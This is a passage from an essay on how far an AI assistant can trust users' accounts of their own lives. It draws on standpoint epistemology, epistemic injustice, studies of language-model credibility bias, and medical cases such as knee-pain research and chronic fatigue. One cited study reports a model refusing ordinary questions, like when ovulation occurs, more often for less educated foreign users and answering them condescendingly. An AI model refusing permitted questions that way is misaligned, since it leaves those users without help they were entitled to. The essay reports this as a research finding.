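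Suppose her manager, when he turned her down, said that the new role involved travel and that she had young children at home. She heard him, so her report deserves as much weight as any recent memory, which usually keeps the gist better than the exact words. She felt humiliated, and nobody is better placed to say so. She has also seen three less experienced men get promoted in four years. That is evidence of a pattern, although she sees only her own department and may more easily remember cases that fit her suspicion.

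She can't observe the manager's motive, and he may not know it himself. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, he could sincerely deny what determined his choice, so his denial is weak evidence. She may be a better judge of his motive than he is, because she has seen how he treats other people. How often employers in her industry pass over women is a public fact, and she can't learn much about it from one career.

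The industry figure also leaves much uncertain about her own case. Suppose that equally qualified men win promotion 30% of the time and women 20%. Of 100 women who apply, 80 are rejected. If all 100 had been men, 30 would have succeeded instead of 20, so at least ten of the 80 were rejected because of their sex, and at most 30 were. Based on the statistics alone, the chance that she was rejected because of her sex is between about 13% and 38%. Suppose it is 25%, and that managers are ten times as likely to mention a woman's children when her sex is the reason as when it isn't. If she reports the remark accurately, the probability rises to 77%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how much the probability can depend on a remark that the assistant can learn about only from her.

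### What standpoint theorists claim

So far, she knows more than the assistant because she was there. According to standpoint epistemology, which has roots in feminist philosophy, her position in society also affects what she can notice. In *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, Toole (2023) imagines a contractor redesigning a city block to make it accessible to people with physical disabilities. The contractor is officially the expert, but if he has no such disability, someone who does may know better what needs changing.

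Toole finds three theses in the school's writings. The situated knowledge thesis holds that people's social identity and material conditions shape their experiences, and so affect what they are in a position to know. Sexism, for instance, may be more apparent to someone who is used to experiencing it. The epistemic privilege thesis holds that social disadvantage can bring advantages in knowledge. The achievement thesis holds that nobody has a standpoint automatically. Alison Wylie wrote in 2003 that people have to struggle for a standpoint, and achieve it by looking critically at how their society produces knowledge and decides what to accept. Sandra Harding argued in 1992 that thinking that starts from marginal lives leads people to question the concepts the sciences use, and that the resulting knowledge is "less partial and distorted".

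The achievement thesis matters for the promotion case because, as Toole points out, noticing sexism is different from understanding how it affects one's treatment at work. Toole compares this understanding to expertise. People acquire it through consciousness-raising, examining their experiences together and working out what lies behind them, much as a mechanic learns through training. Men can take part too, so on Toole's view people who aren't marginalised can also reach the standpoint. Only marginalised people can have the initial advantage, though being marginalised doesn't guarantee it.

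Toole explains the advantage with Christensen's restaurant bill example. The two diners are peers because they have the same evidence and are equally good at using it. A woman who has dealt with sexism for years may have more evidence about it than a male colleague and more practice at interpreting it, which would make her a better judge of it than he is. In terms of Bayes' rule, her experience raises the likelihood ratio of her claims about sexism but not of her claims about arithmetic. This advantage is only a tendency, and it doesn't let her know what a particular manager was thinking.

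### Does oppression itself give the advantage?

The philosopher Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression, because they have more relevant experience and stronger reasons to understand it. But he denies that this knowledge is generally closed to everyone else. His main argument, quoted in Vanello's *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (2025), is that oppression is wrong largely because of how people are treated, for example unequally or with their freedom constrained, and anyone can study that. Being oppressed also doesn't always help people understand oppression. Toole cites Dror's warning that marginalised people can have motives for not seeing their situation clearly, or be particularly under the influence of an ideology that justifies it. Dror concludes that privileged people are often to blame for not knowing about oppression, since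 they could find out.

Vanello agrees with much of this but thinks it leaves something out. A person who has suffered a serious wrong has to make sense of her life as the life of someone it happened to, which is painful. This pain is part of what makes the wrong so bad, so when she describes it, she conveys something about the wrong itself as well as her feelings. Vanello compares Holocaust survivors with historians born later. Historians can explain how widespread antisemitism led to the Holocaust, but nobody would accept their information as a substitute for a survivor's testimony. He claims only that survivors understand something others can't put into words for them, not that they are in a better position overall.

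The user could likewise describe what it's like to look back on ten years of work and suspect that her sex counted against her all along. Promotion statistics would leave that out, so an assistant that answered with statistics alone would miss much of what she was telling it. But Vanello's argument applies to people who have actually been wronged. If the manager chose the other candidate on merit, her pain is just as real, but it isn't evidence of discrimination.

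### Deferring to whoever is in the room

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfémi Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint epistemology but objects to how people apply them. A journalist named Helen offered him a story that she felt she shouldn't write because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. The story was about a low-income community, and neither of them had grown up in one like it. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor whose parents entered the United States as skilled workers. He observes that the same facts that made him unlike the people in the story also made him likely to be on the phone with a journalist. He argues that when listeners defer to whoever is present, the most advantaged members of a group gain control of its agenda and resources, which he calls elite capture. He grants that deference is often an improvement on what came before, and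 that the person they defer to may well know more than anyone else in the room.

An assistant has the same problem on a larger scale, since it hears only from people who are online and choose to write to it. If it treats one engineer's view as the view of women in engineering, it repeats Helen's mistake. It can believe the engineer's account of her own promotion without making that mistake, because she is speaking only for herself.

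Táíwò would rather build institutions that gather information from the people affected. His example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. The city switched to water from the Flint River in April 2014, and within a month residents reported that it was discoloured and had an alarming smell. The state's environmental department insisted that the water was safe and produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents then worked with scientists who had laboratories, handed out sample kits to their neighbours and proved that the water contained dangerous amounts of lead.

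*Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of which sources language models prefer, treats trust in institutions as generally good but notes that marginalised individuals can sometimes be more credible. An assistant that ranked sources by official standing would have told people in Flint that their water was safe. The residents couldn't see or smell the lead, but their reports were an excellent reason to test the water, and the tests found it.

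The user's identity can still matter when the assistant knows little else about her. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, mentions that social location could serve as a proxy for sources of knowledge that a listener can't observe. If she writes only "as a woman in engineering, I can tell you this was sexism", the assistant has little to go on except her identity. It should ask her what happened before it decides how far to defer, because once she describes the remark about her children and the three men, it has some of the evidence that her identity stood in for.

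### Fricker's two injustices

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) gives the best-known account of how listeners fail speakers. It describes two wrongs. The first is testimonial injustice, in which a listener finds a speaker less credible because of prejudice. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) uses the Flint water crisis as an example, because officials kept dismissing residents' complaints that turned out to be right. Doctors who doubt patients' pain are another common example. The second wrong, hermeneutical injustice, happens earlier, when society has no concept for an experience and the person who has it struggles to understand or explain it.

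Fricker describes how an eminent academic repeatedly harassed and touched Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University, in the 1970s. Wood had no established name for what he did. Women who took up her case coined "sexual harassment", which later complainants could use. They had also achieved a standpoint in Toole's sense by working out together what their experiences had in common. Fricker's essay *Epistemic Oppression and Epistemic Privilege* argues that the powerful have an unfair advantage in shaping how everyone understands the social world, which may help explain why experiences like Wood's had no name.

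Philosophers disagree about whether giving someone too much credibility can also be an injustice. Fricker generally reserves the term for giving someone too little. Critics such as José Medina reply that credibility is partly comparative. When the user and her manager give different accounts of a meeting, a listener who believes the manager too readily because he is senior also believes her too little. Too much credibility can also burden the person who receives it, as when Helen treated Táíwò as an authority on a community he had never lived in.

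For an assistant, the comparison matters most when two people's accounts conflict. If it too readily believes a woman who says she felt humiliated, no one else loses credibility. But if it agrees at once that her manager acted out of sexism, because doubting a woman about sexism seems offensive, it may be unfair to the manager, who isn't there to answer. It may also encourage her to bring a legal claim that her evidence won't support.

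### Can an assistant wrong a speaker?

Fricker's definition requires a prejudiced listener, and it is unclear whether software can be prejudiced. Kay and colleagues note that the usual account involves only human beings. They describe generative AI as an "unwitting perpetrator" of social biases picked up from its training data. In what they call amplified testimonial injustice, a model repeats a prejudiced story and people believe it over those whom the story discredits. In one test, ChatGPT was asked to repeat the lie that parents of children killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting were actors, and it did. On this account, the model mainly reproduces an injustice, and the harm depends on people giving the model more credibility than it deserves.

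That fits published falsehoods better than private conversations. If an assistant doubts what a user says about her manager, no person has read her message or disbelieved it. Later writers apply the term more freely. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) calls it a form of testimonial injustice when a system doubts a claim because of who makes it. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) argues that it can even result from training meant to correct prejudice. *Whose Facts Win?*, however, holds that models learn people's credibility preferences from data without having preferences of their own.

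The dispute is more about who is to blame than about what the user loses. The user gets worse advice whether the assistant is prejudiced or only behaves as if it were. Developers can test for this difference in treatment, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible for it, even if we can't hold the software responsible.

The term becomes less useful when it covers every kind of unequal service. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) argues that a system that processes Swahili less well than English in effect treats the Swahili speaker's testimony as less reliable. But misunderstanding someone isn't the same as disbelieving her, since a system with better Swahili data would understand her and might still discount what she says.

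### Worse answers for some users

Early experiments looked at how models treat people rather than whether models believe them. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared models' judgements of speakers of African American English and standard American English. AlDahoul and Zaki cite it as evidence that training can suppress openly stated stereotypes while hidden ones persist.

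Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions, 817 on common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. The table gives percentage accuracy on the science questions when the biography described a man with little education.

| Model | No biography | United States | Iran | China |
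|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 94.1 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Claude Opus (2024) | 95.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 73.7 |

For highly educated users from the same three countries, Claude's accuracy never fell below 91%. Part of the problem was that Claude refused more questions from less educated foreign users, declining 10.9% across the experiments, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused to tell a man from a Russian village when ovulation usually occurs in the menstrual cycle, though it told other users. The researchers also examined some of Claude's responses to less educated users by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of them.

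These results are a poor guide to current assistants because the models date from 2023 and 2024, and few people introduce themselves with lines like "I come from small village in Russia, not much school there". Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies they generated were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effect.

Users can get different answers even without saying who they are. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, studied markers of identity in the wording of users' requests. They found that models applied different standards of medical care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms. Models also recommended lower salaries for non-White applicants than for White ones, but higher salaries for women than for men. The result for women shows that the differences don't always disadvantage the group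 that has historically had less power.

### The same report from different speakers

Arnold and colleagues tested belief directly, using a game with a known right answer. One urn holds mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees one chip and judges which urn it came from. Another participant then reports the colour of a second chip from the same urn. Only the participant can see this chip, so its colour is a private fact. The model rates the participant's reliability from 0 to 1 and updates its answer.

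The participant tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model isn't given this figure. If 70% of the chips in the red urn and 30% of those in the blue urn are red, a truthful report of "red" has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.30, or 2.3. The same report from someone who is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 0.62/0.38, or 1.6. At 50% reliability the ratio is 1, so a model that assumes this reliability gives the report no weight.

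The researchers varied only the participant's description, using 22 versions such as "a Black male professor" and "another participant, who is left-handed". They ran 6,600 sessions across ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The widest racial gap came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna set to reason at length, which discarded 46% of reports from participants described as Black and 9% from those described as white. Among the reports it assessed, its average trust score was slightly higher for Black participants (0.85) than for white participants (0.81). Counting discarded reports as 0.5 changed the averages to 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white participants. Auditors who left out the discarded reports would therefore conclude that the model slightly favoured Black speakers.

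The model justified its answers in terms of fairness. In one session it wrote that it would not adjust for the participant's race, gender or profession and had no independent information about his honesty, and it chose 0.5. But ignoring his race should mean giving his report the same weight as one from an undescribed stranger, who is more likely to be right than wrong about the colour of a chip. In the comparison that Arnold and colleagues use to introduce their findings, the model discarded 13% of reports from an undescribed participant, 17% from a white schoolboy and 77% from a Black schoolboy.

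Other models behaved differently. GPT-5.6 Terra, the larger OpenAI model, discarded somewhat more reports from white participants than from Black ones. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report in 1,320 sessions. It overestimated everyone's reliability, but overestimated Black participants' reliability more. At low reasoning effort, it rated Black participants at about 0.92 and white participants at 0.89. At high effort, the ratings were 0.91 and 0.86. A study that looked only for credibility deficits would overlook this small credibility excess.

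Simple instructions made Luna, at its low-effort setting, discard more reports. When Arnold and colleagues warned it that the participant's reports weren't always accurate, the share it discarded rose from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white ones. When they told it to treat the participant's description as irrelevant, it discarded between 63% and 93% of reports from every group, including participants with no description. Feedback worked better than these instructions. In a twelve-round version, the program scored the model's estimates of reliability and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested. An assistant discussing a missed promotion rarely gets such feedback, because it is almost never told whether the manager really made the remark.

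Identity matters less in the deployed models that AlDahoul and Zaki tested on public facts. They took 800 claims already rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact and attributed each to a fictional social media user, varying his job between versions (for example, line cook, accountant or vice-president). None of seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, was more doubtful of posters with lower-status jobs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more lenient towards them by 0.62 points on a 100-point scale. The models did use the profiles, since all of them were more doubtful of a poster with two earlier posts rated false, which is a sensible reason for doubt.

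AlDahoul and Zaki did find a bias against believing lower-status posters in two open models trained with a recipe called Tülu 3, though it amounted to less than one percentage point. A Llama model with the same starting weights but Meta's own training didn't show it. In one of the affected models, OLMo 2 32B, the researchers could read the poster's job from the internal activity almost perfectly both before and after training. But training reversed the effect of that information: a lower-status job nudged the model towards "true" before training and towards "false" afterwards.

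How credible a speaker seems can also depend on how well the subject suits her. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) attributed the same impressive-sounding nonsense to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. Most of the models tested rated the spiritual leader as more credible, whereas earlier research had found that people trust the scientist more. When the researchers rewrote the nonsense in the vocabulary of physics, the models' order reversed, mainly because the spiritual leader lost credibility. It is still speculation, but if models treat other speakers this way, they might rate a woman as more credible about sexism than about engineering, even when she is an engineer and has given good evidence only for her engineering claims.

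### What remains untested

None of these experiments tests what happens when a user reports something from their own life. In the urn game, the speaker is a third party with a coloured chip. AlDahoul and Zaki used political claims that anyone could check. So did a 2026 study they cite, by Chalehchaleh and colleagues, in which the speaker's gender changed models' true-or-false verdicts. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested what users learn from a model, which may have little to do with how much the model believes them.

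A better test would give assistants the same account of a missed promotion from a woman, a man and someone who doesn't mention their sex. It would then ask for separate probabilities that the manager made the remark, that sex was the reason, and that the industry discriminates. If the remark is equally plausible in each version, the three speakers should get almost the same answer about it. They should also get the same answer about the industry, but not necessarily about the reason. If women in that industry lose promotions because of their sex more often than men do, the woman's explanation starts out more probable, and an assistant that gave all three explanations the same probability would be ignoring relevant evidence.

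The researchers would need to know what happened, as Arnold and colleagues knew the colour of the chip. They could write a full record of an imaginary workplace and let the user describe only what she would have seen and heard. They should also compare the assistant's advice, because it could estimate the same probability for two users and still tell one to keep a dated record of the remark and the other to let it go.

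## Patients' reports of pain

Researchers can write a full record of an imaginary workplace, but not of a patient's pain. A doctor can see on an X-ray that a knee is worn, but she has to ask how much it hurts, and no instrument can prove the answer wrong. An assistant can't examine the user at all, so it is in a similar position with nearly everything users say about their bodies.

### Why the report is the standard

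In 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain, the leading professional body in the field, revised its definition of pain to "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. A note to the definition says that "a person's report of an experience as pain should be respected". Other notes help explain why. Pain is always a personal experience. It differs from nociception, the activity of nerves that respond to harmful stimuli, and can't be inferred from that activity alone.

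There is also a practical reason to rely on patients' reports. If a company sold a scanner that it claimed could measure pain, researchers would have to test it by comparing its readings with what people say they feel. If the readings matched thousands of people's reports but not one person's, researchers might suspect that person of exaggerating, but their only grounds for trusting the scanner would be the other people's reports. Behaviour helps a little, although some people limp without much pain and others hide severe pain. The same problem arose with digital twins, which researchers mostly scored against people's own answers.

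The association's earlier definition, from 1979, had a stronger note saying that many people report pain without any tissue damage, usually for psychological reasons, and that if they regard the experience as pain, "it should be accepted as pain". *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?* explains that the definition was meant to counter the narrow biomedical view that patients whose pain has no identifiable physical cause must have made it up. Such patients are common. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* lists fibromyalgia, chronic low-back pain and chronic migraine among the conditions in which people can feel pain without demonstrable damage.

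The 1979 note treats patients as the authority on whether they are in pain, but not on its cause. It accepts the patient's report of pain and, in the same passage, proposes a psychological cause that many patients would dispute.

A doctor can respect a patient's report of pain without treating it as an exact measurement. According to another of the 2020 notes, people learn the concept of pain through their life experiences, so two patients who both say "seven out of ten" may not feel the same thing. A change in one patient's rating, such as from four last week to seven today, is more useful to her doctor because she is probably using the scale in much the same way both times.

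A standard based on reports works badly for people who can't give them. Critics complained that the 1979 definition from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), which referred to pain "described" in terms of tissue damage, left out infants and patients with dementia. *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?* argues that this was far from obvious. The new definition, which Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) presented for the IASP task force in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, avoids the dispute by requiring only that the experience resemble one that goes with tissue damage. According to *Don't tell me, show me*, the task force spent two years on the revision and consulted IASP members and the public.

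### Disbelieved as ill people

A rule that doctors should respect reports of pain doesn't ensure that they do. Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, argue that chronically ill people are especially vulnerable to what Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, because listeners hold prejudices about illness. One stereotype is that ill people are too frightened to think straight. Another is "the drama queen", whose illness so dominates her that she can't describe it accurately. A clear and sensible account may not overcome these prejudices, because the doctor can conclude that the patient is just having a good day.

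Kidd and Carel think the way hospitals work makes this worse. Consultations are short, staff work in shifts, and standard protocols leave little room for what a patient wants to add. They cite a 1984 study of 74 office visits in which doctors first interrupted after an average of 18 seconds. Only 17 patients (23%) finished their opening statement, and the researchers concluded that doctors lost relevant information as a result.

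Patients who expect to be ignored may stop talking. Kidd and Carel quote a woman who was sitting in a gown that wouldn't close, worried about leaving a wet patch on the chair, when her consultant told her she needed an operation. She took in almost nothing and "said nothing". A consultant who noticed only her silence could easily have thought she had no questions.

Kidd and Carel state most of their argument's limits themselves. They are writing about chronic bodily illness, and they accept that dementia, psychosis and some brain injuries make people less reliable. They also accept that doctors often understand aspects of an illness better than the patient does. But they object to concluding that a patient who doesn't know how a drug works isn't a good source on anything.

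It is harder to show how often prejudice is the reason. A doctor who interrupts after 18 seconds may be rushing because the waiting room is full. In *Privilege Under Review*, Hummel (2026) points out that Fricker's term applies only if prejudice caused the disbelief, which researchers have seldom checked. He reports, without endorsing their view, that some critics consider most such concerns in healthcare unfounded. The doctor misses the same information either way, but the remedy differs, because longer appointments would help a rushed doctor but might do nothing about prejudice.

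There is better evidence of racial prejudice. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, note that Black patients in the United States tend to get weaker pain medication, or none, when white patients with the same signs and symptoms get stronger medication. They cite research in which clinicians wrongly believed that Black people have thicker skin and less sensitive nerve endings. A doctor with those beliefs would discount a Black patient's report of severe pain before examining them.

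### A network trained on what patients said

Black Americans with knee osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joint, report more pain than white Americans whose X-rays look equally bad. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something in the knee that the standard way of reading X-rays misses. The cause affects treatment, because replacing the joint wouldn't remove pain caused by stress.

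Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley tried to find out in a study described in *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). They used X-rays taken at up to five visits over four years from 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. At each visit, participants answered questions about pain in each knee during particular activities, such as fully straightening it. Their answers gave a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning worse pain. Radiologists graded the X-rays from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s and was based on white British patients.

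Developers often train medical networks to reproduce doctors' grades, so the networks tend to miss whatever the doctors miss. These researchers trained theirs mainly to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' findings, to steer it towards medically meaningful features. They then tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays they had not used in training.

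In this test group, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The researchers calculated how much of the gap would remain between patients whose knees were equally bad, measuring severity once by the radiologists' grade and once by the network's prediction. They made the same comparisons for income and education.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap at equal radiologists' grade | Gap at equal network score | Share explained by grade | Share explained by network |
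|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Incomes below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The network accounted for 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did. The estimates are imprecise, but their 95% confidence intervals (33% to 56% for the network and 3% to 16% for the grade) do not overlap.

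The network's only input was the X-ray. Stanford HAI's article wrongly says that the algorithm also evaluated data such as race and income. The network might still have picked up race from the X-ray and simply predicted more pain for Black patients, in which case the result would mean little. The researchers therefore checked whether its score predicted pain within each racial group, and found that it did so better than the radiologists' grade.

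They also trained a version on data that included no Black patients, so it can't have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still explained roughly a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Versions trained on equally large but diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The researchers concluded that diversity in the training data had helped, presumably because some painful features are more common in the knees of Black patients.

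### What the knees show about the reports

The study is good evidence that the patients' reports contained physical information that the standard grade left out. A doctor who concluded from a low grade that the pain must come from somewhere else would often have been wrong. The reports also had some clinical value for prediction. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those whose X-rays the network scored one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. The network's score also slightly predicted which patients' grades from radiologists would get worse. It had learned from patients' reports to detect early signs of damage that radiologists could see only later.

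However, the study can't show that the reports were accurate, because it used them as the ground truth. If every patient had overstated their pain by ten points, the network would have learned to add ten points too, and the results wouldn't have revealed the error.

Leskovec, the Stanford computer scientist on the team, went further than the data when he told Stanford HAI that "the pain is, in fact, in the knee, not somewhere else". More than half of the racial gap in pain remained after the researchers accounted for the network's score. Some of the remainder may come from damage that doesn't appear on an X-ray, and some from stress or differences in how people use the scale. The researchers couldn't say which features of the knee the network was using. Grote and Keeling add that the team assumed a cause inside the knee without explaining how it produces the pain. Decades of heavy work, for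 instance, could change the joint in a way the network detects and also cause pain in other ways.

The network is also a poor guide to any one patient's pain. Its score explained 16% of the variation in reported pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. This is enough to study differences between large groups, but a doctor who wants to know how much a particular knee hurts still has to ask the patient.

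Under the association's definition, these patients were entitled to have their reports of pain respected whether or not anyone found a cause, so it would be a mistake to read the study as finally proving that they were in pain. If the network had found nothing in the X-rays, it would have been sensible to conclude that the cause lay elsewhere or that X-rays don't show it. A clinic that believed patients only when the network's results matched their reports would still be relying on an inadequate test.

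### Who decides about the knee

The network's score could still change who gets an operation. The researchers simulated a rule under which surgeons would consider replacing a knee if the patient reported severe pain and the X-ray looked severe. When they judged the X-rays by the network's score instead of the radiologists' grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative because they never observed how surgeons decide, and nobody in the study had an operation because of the score.

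Grote and Keeling ask whether it would be fair to use such a network if it were more accurate for Black patients than for white ones. The study doesn't establish this, so they assume it for the sake of argument. The network would fail the usual statistical tests of fairness, which require equal accuracy or equal error rates across groups. Grote and Keeling reply that patients are affected by the final decision, which a clinician makes after seeing the score. If clinicians underestimate Black patients' pain, a network especially good at detecting its causes could make the final decisions fairer than a network equally accurate for everyone.

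This depends on how clinicians use the score, and Grote and Keeling give reasons for doubt. In an experiment on criminal justice, people who saw an algorithm's risk scores judged Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A clinician who distrusts Black patients' reports might also distrust their high scores. Clinicians may also struggle if they have to use different diagnostic standards for different groups.

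Under this argument, the patient has little role once the network has its training data, although she will live with the new joint. She knows whether she can manage the stairs and whether she would accept months of recovery to walk further. The score is evidence about whether surgery might help, but whether it's worth having also depends on her answers.

### Chronic fatigue: the symptom and its cause

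Better measurement eventually supported the knee patients' reports, but it hasn't resolved the disagreement about chronic fatigue syndrome, also known as myalgic encephalomyelitis (CFS/ME). In *Striking the balance with epistemic injustice in healthcare*, Byrne (2020) describes the typical symptoms as disabling fatigue that lasts at least six months and doesn't improve with rest, worsening after exertion, pain, and problems with sleep and thinking. When she wrote, there was no accepted biological marker, and doctors, researchers and patients disagreed about whether the illness was neurological, psychiatric or several conditions under one name.

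Kidd and Carel use chronic fatigue syndrome as an example of an illness whose patients receive too little credibility. They write that many doctors consider it psychiatric and so explain away patients' reports of bodily symptoms. Blease and colleagues, whose analysis Byrne discusses, argue that "uncertainty about the condition translates into uncertainty about its sufferers". One general practitioner described "a certain personality trait that is chronic fatigue waiting to happen", and a survey found that many trainee doctors thought of the illness as mere tiredness.

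Byrne agrees that prejudice against these patients is real, but she thinks some critics see it too readily. Blease and colleagues count slow or reluctant diagnosis as a sign of disbelief. Byrne replies that doctors diagnose the illness by ruling out others, which takes time, and that they may also hesitate because they fear getting it wrong or know of no effective treatment. One doctor warned that a label could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Blease and colleagues took this as evidence of negative stereotyping, but Byrne points to a large literature on how a diagnosis can change how people experience and interpret their symptoms. She adds that assuming prejudice without good evidence could itself be unjust to doctors.

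We can't tell from the quotations alone which reading is right, because a doctor who disbelieves the patient and one who doubts only the label could both delay the diagnosis. The difference would show in how they respond to the symptoms. A doctor who says "I don't know what is causing this, but I can see that you can't work, so let's plan around that" believes the patient and doubts only the diagnosis, whereas one who hears "I can't get out of bed the day after a short walk" and writes down "tired" has doubted the patient's own account.

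Patients are the best source on how they feel after a short walk and how long the feeling lasts. They don't have the same authority on whether the cause lies in the immune system, and neither does a doctor who tells them without evidence that it's all psychological. But their reports are still evidence about the cause. If a patient reliably gets worse the day after exertion, any theory of her illness has to explain that, and any plan that involves exercise has to take it into account.

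### Medical records and the patient's word

An assistant connected to medical records may rely too heavily on whatever they contain, as doctors are often tempted to do. Armstrong and Winter (2026), in *The ethical application of artificial intelligence in digital health*, use the term misrecognition for what happens when systems represent patients by what is easy to record, such as costs, appointments and coded symptoms, and miss what matters most in living with an illness. They cite a widely used American algorithm that used healthcare costs to measure how ill people were. Black patients often had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same score.

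Their main example is pulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Doctors can measure it precisely, but the measurements leave out much of what patients cope with, such as waking at night afraid of not being able to breathe. The designers of a questionnaire called emPHasis-10 therefore interviewed patients before writing it. It asks about topics such as energy, confidence and independence. Armstrong and Winter recommend using such questionnaires alongside clinical measurements, because patients' expectations, placebo effects and the way people report symptoms can influence the answers.

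In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue that people control a medical system only if its behaviour responds to the reasons of everyone concerned, including patients. A system can't respond to reasons that patients had no chance to give. They add that inviting patients to take part isn't enough if the people in charge then ignore what they say.

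Hummel doubts that setting a patient's word aside is always wrong. Airline passengers care a lot about how the pilot flies, but most of them know nothing about flying, so leaving them out of the cockpit does them no injustice. If a tested system predicted addiction better than patients and doctors could, its prediction might deserve more weight than their judgment on that question. He argues that the decision should depend on relative accuracy and whether the system leads to better care.

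Hummel applies this to NarxCare, an American system that uses prescription data to score patients' risk from opioid painkillers. In a study that compared one of its scores with a standard screening test for substance use, patients whom the score wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. People in pain may well need more prescriptions, so a score based on prescriptions can wrongly flag them as at risk because they are ill. Hummel concludes that NarxCare wrongs patients and clinicians, because clinics in effect have to use it even though they know relevant facts that it gets wrong.

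His test gives different results for addiction and pain. Researchers can follow up on whether a patient becomes addicted and compare the outcome with a prediction. But they have no better standard for how much she hurts now than her own report, so a system could hardly show that it was more accurate. An assistant may reasonably tell a user that she could be underestimating her risk of addiction, but it has no similar basis for telling her that her back hurts less than she says.

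### Asking as well as believing

Believing a user's report isn't enough to give her good advice, because she may leave out what matters most. The woman with the headache has told her assistant that it throbs behind her left eye. This is true, but she hasn't said how quickly the headache came on, and she may not know that this is important.

As an invented example, suppose 2 in 1,000 people who describe a headache like hers have a cause that needs emergency care. Suppose also that, when asked, half of the people with such a cause say the pain reached full strength within a minute, compared with 1 in 100 of the others. If she says yes, the likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.01 = 50, and the probability of an emergency rises from 0.2% to about 9%. If she says no, it falls to about 0.1%. So an assistant that believed her completely but never asked how quickly the pain peaked could still give her dangerous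 advice.

The user feels the headache, but the assistant can know some of the details that distinguish a dangerous headache from an ordinary one. Kidd and Carel report that doctors often complain of patients who supply irrelevant information, but patients can hardly be blamed for this, because knowing what is relevant takes medical training. An assistant should therefore ask when and how the headache began, and about fever, a recent blow to the head, weakness, changes in vision and medicines. If an answer suggests an emergency, it should stop asking questions and tell the user to get help at once.

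An assistant should usually let the patient finish first. Sending a page of advice in response to her opening line is much like interrupting her. An open question, such as what else she has noticed, may bring out something a fixed list of questions would miss. Armstrong and Winter mention that patients may tell an AI tool sensitive things they wouldn't tell a clinician, which makes the open question more valuable.

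Asking what a patient can do is often more useful than asking for a pain score. The knee questionnaire covered particular movements for this reason. An assistant can ask "Can you climb the stairs, and could you last month?" and compare the answers over time. It should avoid suggesting the answer. If it asks whether the pain is stabbing, the patient may agree because she can't think of a better word, much as people defended photographs they hadn't chosen.

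A run of questions can sound like doubt, especially to someone whom doctors have dismissed before. The assistant can reduce this by acknowledging the pain and saying why it's asking. Suppose a user writes, "my knee is agony, but the X-ray was fine, so they say it's stress". The assistant could say that people can have severe knee pain with a normal X-ray, and that a normal X-ray doesn't show that stress is the cause. It could then ask when the pain is worst and whether the knee locks or gives way, and help her organize the answers for her next appointment. If she replies that she's sure it's a torn ligament, the assistant should believe her about the pain just as firmly, and treat the tear as a possibility for a clinician to check.

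Users sometimes report someone else's pain. A daughter may write that her father, who has dementia, has a sore hip. She has no first-person authority over his pain, but she may have watched him every day for years. Armstrong and Winter note that health systems easily overlook what carers know. The assistant should ask what she has seen, such as whether he winces when he stands or has stopped putting weight on one leg. If he can still answer simple questions, it should suggest that she ask him too.

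## Refusing treatment on a mistaken belief

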